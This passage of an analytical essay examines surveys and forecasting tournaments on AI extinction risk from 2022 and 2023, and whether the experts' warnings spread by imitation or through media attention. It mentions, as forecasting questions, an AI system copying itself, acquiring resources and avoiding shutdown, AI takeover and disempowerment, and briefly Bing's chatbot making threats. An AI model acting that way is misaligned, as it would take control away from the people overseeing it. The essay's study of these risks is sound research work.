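The figures also cover more than extinction. AI Impacts included "disempowerment" to count futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. It concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for extinction alone, and that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. A journalist who reports the result as a "risk of extinction" may be overstating the extinction risk that respondents reported.

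### Who chose to answer

In each year, more than four-fifths of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If worried people were more likely to take part, both surveys would overstate the field's concern. AI Impacts tried to prevent this in 2023 by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It estimates that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Those people could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

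The best check on whether highly concerned respondents skewed the results is the group who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had little reason to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote a cause, but their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. The median among people who had thought a lot about those effects was 9%. An excess of highly concerned respondents could therefore have raised the mean, but it doesn't explain why the median was as high as 5%.

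Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The survey therefore underrepresents industry researchers and well-established scientists, who issued many of the public warnings in 2023. Among those who replied, though, researchers in industry and academia had the same median estimate of 5%.

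A bias in who chose to respond would mostly cancel out of the comparison if it was equally strong in both years. But a year of headlines could have made worried researchers keener to answer, or made sceptics tired of the subject. The published data would not show either effect.

Some critics suspected that AI Impacts wanted to please its funders. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith had written his report on power-seeking AI, paid for the 2023 survey. AI Impacts answers that funding for such work is easy to find and that much of the survey's money went to paying respondents, to reduce bias. The results are also some reassurance, because a group trying to exaggerate the danger would probably not have wanted to report that the mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes had fallen by a third.

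### How opinions from 2022 became news in 2023

The results of the second survey did not appear until January 2024, so anyone who quoted ESPAI in the spring of 2023 was quoting opinions from before ChatGPT. By late May, AI Impacts had listed nine pieces from that year that cited the 2022 survey, five of them in *The New York Times* and the others in *Bloomberg*, *Vox*, *The Economist* and *Politico*. People who cited the survey sometimes gave its total of 738 replies alongside the 10% median, which came from only 162 of those replies.

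A second survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), was conducted in May and June 2022. It asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, whether they agreed with a list of controversial statements. One statement was that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed.

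The 36% of respondents who agreed were saying that an AI catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war was plausible, not estimating p(doom). Someone could reasonably call such a catastrophe plausible whether they put its chance at 1% or 50%, and it might leave most of humanity alive. Some respondents found the comparison with nuclear war too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement, so Michael and colleagues thought 36% understated how many were seriously concerned about harm from AI. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the data, the design and the use.

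The sample was also less representative than ESPAI's. The results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who had published enough to qualify. Of the respondents, 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how many of their peers would agree with each statement, a rare direct test of pluralistic ignorance. 58% agreed that AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents predicted a similar split. They evidently knew, half a year before ChatGPT, that many of their peers took AGI seriously. This is slight evidence against the claim that concern was widespread but hidden, although a person can think AGI is important without fearing extinction, and may still hesitate to say so in public.

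The results reached a much larger audience in April 2023 through Stanford HAI's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), which included the NLP survey in its chapter on public opinion, along with polls by other organisations. On 10 April, Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, reported the 36% as a finding from a new Stanford report. He referred to "researchers surveyed by Stanford", although Stanford had not carried out the survey, and did not mention that the answers dated from the previous spring. His article opened with the success of ChatGPT, so readers would naturally have assumed that the researchers were reacting to it.

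Later reports repeated the confusion or added to it. On 3 May Fortune attributed the figure to a Stanford survey "published in April" and described the respondents as AI and computer science researchers in general. Fox News correctly credited researchers from three universities. Futurism treated the survey as a glimpse of what the AI industry thought, but 73% of the respondents worked in universities and only 22% in industry. Common Dreams put the 36% directly after Hinton's remark that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, which made an opinion from 2022 and a warning from March 2023 appear to be part of the same trend.

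The worst distortion came from a company that sells private browsing software. It claimed that more than a third of "credible AI experts" believe AI will cause a nuclear-level catastrophe this century, when the respondents had agreed only that it plausibly could. IT-Online, a South African site, repeated the claim but, unlike Bove, told its readers that the survey dated from May and June 2022.

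## Forecasters who were asked to argue it out

The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey spent about 15 minutes on it and didn't have to defend their figures. By contrast, in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, had 169 people argue for months about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, it invited some of the most sceptical of them to debate people who were worried about AI. Neither the debate nor GPT-4 changed the sceptics' views much, though their forecasts of AI progress have since proved inaccurate.

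### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half the participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biology. The others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions. The questions in those competitions were mostly about politics and economics over a few months or years, so doing well on them is limited evidence that someone can forecast the year 2100.

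According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing down their reasons. The institute gave prizes for good reasoning as well as for accuracy. Because it could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores.

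| Median forecast for AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

"Catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The specialists' extinction estimate for 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

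Participants who scored well on reciprocal scoring were less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. This might mean that better forecasters see less danger. Hadshar suggests it might instead be because superforecasters beat the specialists mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

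The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, but the institute published them in July 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement. A reader that summer could easily have mistaken the superforecasters' 0.38% for a response to Hinton and Bengio.

The results did lower one well-known estimate. In *The Extinction Tournament*, published on Astral Codex Ten on 20 July, Scott Alexander wrote that he had reduced his probability that AI would cause extinction from 33% to about 20–25%. His own reasoning still gave him about 33%, but he deferred to the many careful people who disagreed.

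He would have moved further if he had not read an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried than most. McCluskey hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, so participants had little time for each. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, like earlier excitement about AI, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. If McCluskey is right, the tournament is poor evidence that the arguments for AI risk are weak, because many participants had barely considered them.

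### Eight weeks of debate in spring 2023

The institute designed its second project partly to test that kind of complaint. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a debate among 22 people from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the probability above 10%. It found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

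This time they discussed only AI. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on the subject, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
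| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

These figures are for existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not count, so the definition is narrower than Ord's.

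Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six explained that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public opinion that had culminated in "a public statement by most of the leading figures", presumably the extinction statement of 30 May.

The sceptics moved in both directions. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

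Participants gave their first forecasts after GPT-4 came out, so the project could not detect any change that ChatGPT or GPT-4 had already caused. Some of the concerned group may have raised their estimates in March and then lowered them in May. This matters less for the sceptics, whose median of 0.10% in April leaves little room for a large earlier rise.

### Why the gap stayed open

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement between the two groups, because at the end each group could state the other's main arguments well. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out an argument on that group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The sceptics' own list began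 with the opposite argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong, and Yudkowsky and his critics differ in the same way.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. Participants and staff suggested about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts, and the institute collected forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR (formerly ARC Evals) or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't. But on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

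Arithmetic partly explains the small effect. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't see more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Likewise, if a worried person is at 25% and sees a 20% chance of news that would lower their estimate to 6.2%, the absence of that news can raise it only to 29.7%. So no one could have expected a single question to close most of the gap, although several surprising answers together might.

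The groups also agreed that AI would probably become highly capable this century, which many public arguments treat as the main issue. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

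The forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median probability of a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years was 30% among sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The groups still disagreed about the near future, and not only about whether a few people would survive. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave it 1%.

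Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to beliefs that go beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, thought that killing everyone would be very hard, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theory.

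Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One thought that people who predict a break with the past have to offer a theory, since precedent can't support them. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their good judgement is a strong sign that this one is too. He added that AI safety researchers have a personal stake, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right. His first point is better, but the failure to persuade is weaker evidence if the sceptics' distrust of theory would have led them to reject a correct argument too.

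Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted peer's change of mind would suggest that new evidence had appeared. This reliance on peers also means that a few people changing their minds could shift a whole group's view.

### Metaculus forecasts

Estimates did rise on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts. Alexander reported that the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity went from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% in July 2023. In Metaculus forecasts that give more weight to people with better records, the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 3.1% in June 2022 to 6.2% in September 2023, and the probability of near extinction rose from 1.6% to 3.4%.

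The two methods give different levels of risk, but the estimate at least doubles in both. The likelihood ratios are between 2 and 3, about what GPT-4 could reasonably justify. The first readings date from months before ChatGPT, so some of the increase may have come earlier. The readings also do not cover the end of 2023.

The risk of a catastrophe from any cause rose much less in Alexander's figures, from 30% to 38%, so the share due to AI went from a fifth to about two-fifths. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* includes a direct question about that share, and in 2026 its 468 forecasters put it at 25%. Part of the rise may have later reversed, but the lower figure may also reflect a change in who was forecasting, because people often join and leave such questions.

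Metaculus forecasts of distant disasters deserve caution. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* lists a forecast of 0.3% for human extinction before 2100 alongside others that imply a 3.7% or 12% chance of losing more than 95% of the population. These can all be true, since a 95% loss would still leave about 400 million people, but different people answer each question and nobody has to make the answers consistent. One user half-jokingly advised giving extinction the lowest possible probability, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if it happened.

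### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
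| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the gold medal in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the actual result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Together, the results favour trusting the specialists about AI by a ratio of about 3 to 1, because all four mostly reflect the same fact, that AI improved faster than expected. Multiplying the four ratios would give 65 to 1, but that would treat the results as independent evidence.

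The superforecasters' assumption of slow change worked better for green technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the specialists more so. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and how much long-term danger they saw.

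Underrating AI progress explains only part of the superforecasters' low extinction figure. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters remained well below the specialists and very far below the concerned group's 20% in 2023. The rest of the gap depends on how dangerous AGI would be, which scores on a mathematics test can't settle. The superforecasters may be wrong about that too, since people who mistook real progress for hype could also misjudge what a more capable system might do.

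The debate in spring 2023 showed that a careful person could look closely at GPT-4 and the arguments without becoming alarmed. The sceptics spent 80 hours on the subject during the busiest weeks of public alarm, talked repeatedly with people who were worried, and ended almost where they had started. This gives some support to the view that the superforecasters stayed calm while others followed a fashion. The tournament can't support that view, because its forecasts closed before any such fashion began. But the sceptics' steadiness does not show that the people who became alarmed were following a fashion, because the institute had picked the sceptics for their low estimates, and such people may be the hardest to move. On Metaculus, where nobody was selected for scepticism, the estimates rose.

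The ESPAI medians had also stayed flat, and the researchers surveyed had not been chosen for their doubts. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the specialists at 9%.

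## Whether the statements spread by imitation and media attention

The people who spoke out in the spring of 2023 followed the same news, and many of them knew each other. If they were copying one another, the number of alarmed experts would exaggerate how many had reached their views independently. They did influence each other, though this is clearer in their decisions to speak than in the probabilities they gave. Geoffrey Hinton, the best-documented case of a famous researcher adjusting his probability to other people's, lowered it.

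### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) how sensible people can end up ignoring what they know. In their model, people decide one after another whether to do something, and each sees what the earlier ones did but not why.

Suppose people are deciding whether to raise the alarm about AI, and the danger is equally likely to be serious or not. Each person's private signal, such as their own impression of GPT-4, is right 70% of the time. Anyone who finds the two possibilities equally likely tosses a coin to decide.

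1. Ann's signal says there is danger, so she raises the alarm. Everyone can infer her signal from this.
2. Bob raises the alarm too if his signal agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees two alarms, but her own signal says there is no danger.

If the danger is serious, the chance of two alarms is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. If it isn't, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. Two alarms are therefore about 3.05 times as likely if the danger is serious. Carol's own signal multiplies the odds by 3/7, which brings them to about 1.31 to 1, or a 57% probability that the danger is serious. So she raises the alarm, even though her own signal suggests the danger isn't serious.

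The next person learns nothing from Carol's choice, because she would have joined whichever signal she received. That person is in the same position as Carol was and also joins, as does everyone after them. An outsider who treated ten alarms as independent signals would put the odds of serious danger at (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. The correct odds are still 3.05 to 1, a probability of about 75%.

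With these numbers, a cascade ends in the wrong answer about 25% of the time. Someone relying only on their own signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps only slightly. If people could see each other's signals as well as their decisions, a large group would almost always get the answer right.

A respected person who speaks first makes the problem worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 research review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, explains that if the first speaker is even slightly better informed than the others, the second already follows her and the whole group relies on one signal. The review gives the example of judges in the ancient Jewish high court, who voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces this effect. In 2023 the order was closer to most senior first, since Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke early and hundreds of less famous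 people signed the extinction statement after them.

### Why signatures cascade more easily than percentages

Carol's alarm hid her doubts because she had only two options. If people state probabilities instead, the doubts become visible. Suppose Ann says 70% and Bob, whose signal agrees with hers, says 84%. What Carol says then depends on her own signal:

| What Carol sees | If her signal says no danger | If her signal says danger | What others learn from her |
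|---|---|---|---|
| Two yes-or-no alarms | She believes 57% and joins | She believes 88% and joins | Nothing |
| Stated probabilities of 70% and 84% | She says 70% | She says 93% | Her signal |

Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades usually don't occur when people can adjust their actions to match small differences in belief. People can only either sign a letter or not, so the two open letters were more prone to a cascade than a series of p(doom) figures would have been.

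In the model, Ann, Bob and Carol observe refusals as well as alarms, but a letter lists only the people who agreed to sign it. A researcher who read the 350 names under the extinction statement couldn't tell whether the organisers had approached 400 people or 4,000.

Percentages give less protection than the table suggests. Many people round to 10% or 20%, and others give a range as wide as Jan Leike's 10–90%, so two people with quite different evidence may give the same answer. Speakers also meant different things by "doom", which made it hard to infer their evidence from their numbers.

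### Speaking out without a change of mind

In a cascade, people learn from each other, even if they learn badly. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model shows how speaking out can spread even when nobody learns anything. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will.

The number of researchers who publicly state a high risk of catastrophe can change greatly without any change in what they believe. Suppose 100 researchers all privately put the risk at 20%, but differ in how many others must speak before they will. The first will speak regardless, the second needs one other person to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. All 100 end up speaking. If the second researcher instead needs two others, only the first speaks. An observer would then see one eccentric rather than an alarmed profession, although all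 100 believe the same thing as before.

Pluralistic ignorance could keep such thresholds high, because someone who thinks few colleagues share a worry may expect them to laugh at it. A famous speaker makes ridicule less likely. In October 2024, just after Hinton won a Nobel Prize in physics, a forum user asked *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* Hinton's worry had barely changed the user's own view, and most replies valued him mainly for persuading the public and people in power. One reply treated his concern more as evidence that worrying about AI "isn't silly" than as evidence that the worry is correct.

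Those users already knew the arguments well and were answering long after Hinton had left Google, so their replies can't show what happened in May 2023. But the distinction between a worry that is correct and one that isn't silly is useful, because a speaker can make it easier for others to admit to an estimate of 20% without giving them any reason to raise it to 30%.

The 2022 survey of language researchers by Michael and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether people misjudged their peers' views, and it found no large error about AGI. This result is more informative because the survey did detect a large error on another question, where respondents greatly underestimated how many of their peers wanted the field to learn more from neighbouring disciplines. But respondents chose their predictions from bands 20 percentage points wide, so the survey could have missed a modest misjudgement.

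### The order of the statements in spring 2023

The statements do not clearly fit a pattern of imitation, in which later speakers would have followed earlier ones and mentioned them. Sam Altman made his "lights out for all of us" remark on 17 January, according to AI Impacts, two months before the pause letter. In late March, CBS published Hinton's interview and Bengio signed the letter within a few days of each other, and neither seems to have been following the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* responded to the letter, but he had held the article's views for years.

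Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes Bengio on 5 April attributing his change of opinion to an "unexpected acceleration" in the technology. By May he was also responding to Hinton. Fortune reported that on 3 May he worried that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help. Hinton's talk that month shaped Bengio's own argument about digital systems, but Bengio had already expressed alarm publicly by then.

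Journalists and other interviewers prompted many of the statements. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes part of the March interview. The interviewer asked about the danger of much smarter systems and the chance of extinction, and Hinton responded to the first question by discussing what President Putin might do with AI. Leike and Victoria Krakovna also gave their figures in answer to interviewers.

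An important reason for part of the increase in public estimates is probably that researchers were asked for them more often. This would have produced more estimates even if nobody had changed their mind or copied anyone. A researcher who had privately put the probability of catastrophe at 15% for years would have had few occasions to say so in 2021 and many in 2023.

### Who defers to whom

The evidence of deference is better for timelines than for the risk itself. *Deference on AI timelines* reports a survey from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. It asked 91 users of two forums to rank the three people whose views on the arrival of advanced AI they relied on most. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long forecasting report. Both answers were at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul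 Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

These few people's views are less independent than they look. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. But anyone could answer the survey, and the respondents were probably not typical even of forum users. A reader also suspected that people like to claim they think for themselves, which would make deference look rarer than it is.

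Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, worried that people were treating each other's timelines as independent when all of them came from the same ten people or so. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n people give equally accurate estimates, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, together their estimates are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

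independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. Nobody has measured the correlation among the people who gave p(doom) figures in 2023, but they had read many of the same essays and often commented on each other's drafts.

Deference doesn't necessarily make people more alarmed. In 2024 Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." Taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, he considered 10% to 20% plausible. Few well-known people have given both an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate, and the gap between Hinton's is large. Suppose his colleagues averaged 5%, which was the median answer to one of the AI Impacts questions. To get from 50% to 15%, he would have to give his own judgement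 a weight of only about 22%:

0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% ≈ 15%.

The campaign website If Anyone Builds It quotes Hinton as thinking the risk is above 50% but leaves out his adjustment for other people's views. A reader who defers to that figure is relying on a number that Hinton didn't think he should give without the adjustment.

TechSpot reported that Hinton later said he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Elon Musk on a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes over, and that he called the estimate "just a wild guess". Several people may give the same range without copying each other, because people who are guessing tend to choose round numbers, and anyone who averages their own view with other people's will end up near the middle.

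Scott Alexander also lowered his estimate in July 2023 because others disagreed. If everyone in a group moves halfway towards its average, their estimates come closer together but the average stays the same. Deference raises the average only when people give extra weight to those who are more worried, perhaps because they hear from the more worried people more often. Suppose nine researchers estimate 5% and a tenth estimates 50%, for an average of 9.5%. If the nine hear only from the tenth and move a quarter of the way towards 50%, they reach about 16%, and the average roughly doubles to nearly 20%.

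News coverage could have raised the stated probabilities by giving the most space to the most frightening estimates. There is little sign of this among AI researchers in general, whose average answers to the AI Impacts questions on extinction hardly changed between 2022 and 2023.

### News coverage as a cause of alarm

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how publicity can make a danger seem more likely. People tend to judge the probability of an event by how easily they can think of examples. In what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade, someone expresses a fear, others repeat it, and the repetition makes it easier to recall and so more plausible. Some people repeat it because they have learned from others, and some do so to win approval or avoid criticism.

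Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety fit the description, since both wanted the public to pay more attention to AI risk. Kuran and Sunstein allow that such campaigners may be altruistic, and that they often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. Their examples of harmful cascades are mostly scares about small risks, and the two sides disagree about whether the risk from AI is small.

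Human extinction is also an odd case for the theory, because people have no past examples to recall. They think instead of films, the threats from Bing's chatbot, and other people's warnings. Repeated warnings could therefore have a particularly strong effect on someone who knows little else about the subject.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) found in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* that coverage of AI on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites rose tenfold after the release of ChatGPT. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, covering the six months before the release and the six months after. They used software to label the situation described in each of about 49,000 sentences, such as a warning with a speaker and a topic, and also read samples of the sentences. After the release, articles connected AI with danger more often and focused more on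 experts and political leaders.

This is consistent with warnings from prominent people becoming news in themselves. But Ryazanov and colleagues measured coverage of AI, not of extinction, and they don't claim to know what caused the change. They left out *The New York Times* and other paywalled newspapers, although the *Times* published some of the most influential stories. They found articles through Google's search engine, which may favour recent ones and so exaggerate the increase. Their data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so they miss most of the coverage it received.

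*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles, suggests that extinction was a fairly small part of the increase in AI coverage. It sorted the articles by the kind of risk they argued about. After ChatGPT, articles on short-term risks, such as police use of unreliable facial recognition, increased most. Articles on long-term risks, including one that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, increased more modestly. Most articles made no argument about risk. Sweden may differ from the United States, where most of the famous warnings appeared, but counting articles about AI will probably overestimate coverage of extinction.

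Fear of disapproval does not seem to have silenced sceptics either. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported on 15 June that Yann LeCun considered the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Strong pressure on researchers to sound worried would have given LeCun, one of the most famous among them, reason to be more careful. Kuran and Sunstein allow for local cascades, limited to one group, and people may have felt some pressure of this kind on forums where many gave high estimates. In much of academic computer science, the pressure could just as easily have been to sound unworried.

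### Whether warnings moved their audiences

A poll with the same wording before ChatGPT and after the spring of 2023 would be a good test of whether the warnings affected the public. The best-known poll can't be used this way because it asked about a sentence that the Center for AI Safety published only in May 2023. The polling company YouGov showed the sentence to 1,001 American voters that July, and 70% agreed with it. Taylor's report that almost half of chief executives in a poll thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years also gives no earlier figure for comparison.

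Two audiences answered the same question before and after hearing the arguments. At a Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The audience voted at the start and at the end. Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, although 92% had said at the start that they might change their minds.

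The vote totals moved by a net 3 points. Munk Debates (2023) described this as only 3% of the audience changing their opinions, but the totals would have moved by the same amount if 20% had switched to one side and 17% to the other.

The second vote was also unreliable. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) explains that the voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email, and it is unclear how many did. If a different 500 people had answered each time, a gap of 3 points would be about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The debate is decent evidence that two famous scientists didn't produce a large rise in alarm when two others were there to answer them. But after three months of headlines, two-thirds of the audience already agreed with the motion, which left fewer people to persuade.

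Von Wendt, who thought the case for a threat was much stronger, suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal had made LeCun seem moderate. Yudkowsky's near certainty of catastrophe may have had the same effect on the other side that spring, making Bengio's 20% sound cautious, though this is speculation.

Bengio also commented under the post to correct von Wendt, who had listed 10–50% as Bengio's probability of existential risk. The figure was a forecast for the arrival of superhuman AI, which Bengio had got by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands. Most of them knew little or nothing about AI safety.

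A talk by one speaker had a clearer effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

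The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. How far people moved depended on what they already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
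| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The model of cascades predicts a pattern like this, because people with little information of their own have the most reason to follow others. But newcomers would also change their views the most if they were hearing good arguments for the first time. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the experts' result comes from only two people.

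Other features of the study probably exaggerate the effect. People who chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were already far more worried than most AI researchers. The study had no comparison group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later, so the rise may have faded.

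The Toronto and Harvard results are compatible if audiences respond to the balance of what they hear. In Toronto each side had two well-known scientists, while at Harvard one committed advocate answered a moderator's questions. People who followed the news in May 2023 probably heard more from worried scientists than from sceptical ones, so their situation may have been closer to that of the Harvard audience.

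### Why timing cannot settle the question

Most of the famous warnings came in the eleven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. This timing does not show whether people were imitating each other or were alarmed by the model itself. Even if the model alarmed them, they would have spoken at different times that spring, depending on how long they took to think about it and when a reporter called. More exact dates would not help much, because they would not show when each person changed their mind.

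Better evidence would be private estimates, written down before and after GPT-4 came out, by people who had not yet heard what their colleagues thought. No such records are public for Hinton or Bengio. Cascades should be easier to break than beliefs based on strong evidence. In the example with Ann, Bob and Carol, one public signal against the danger, as accurate as Carol's own, would make the next person rely on their own signal again. Events since 2023 have not clearly tested that year's alarm in this way, because much of the news has been about more capable systems.

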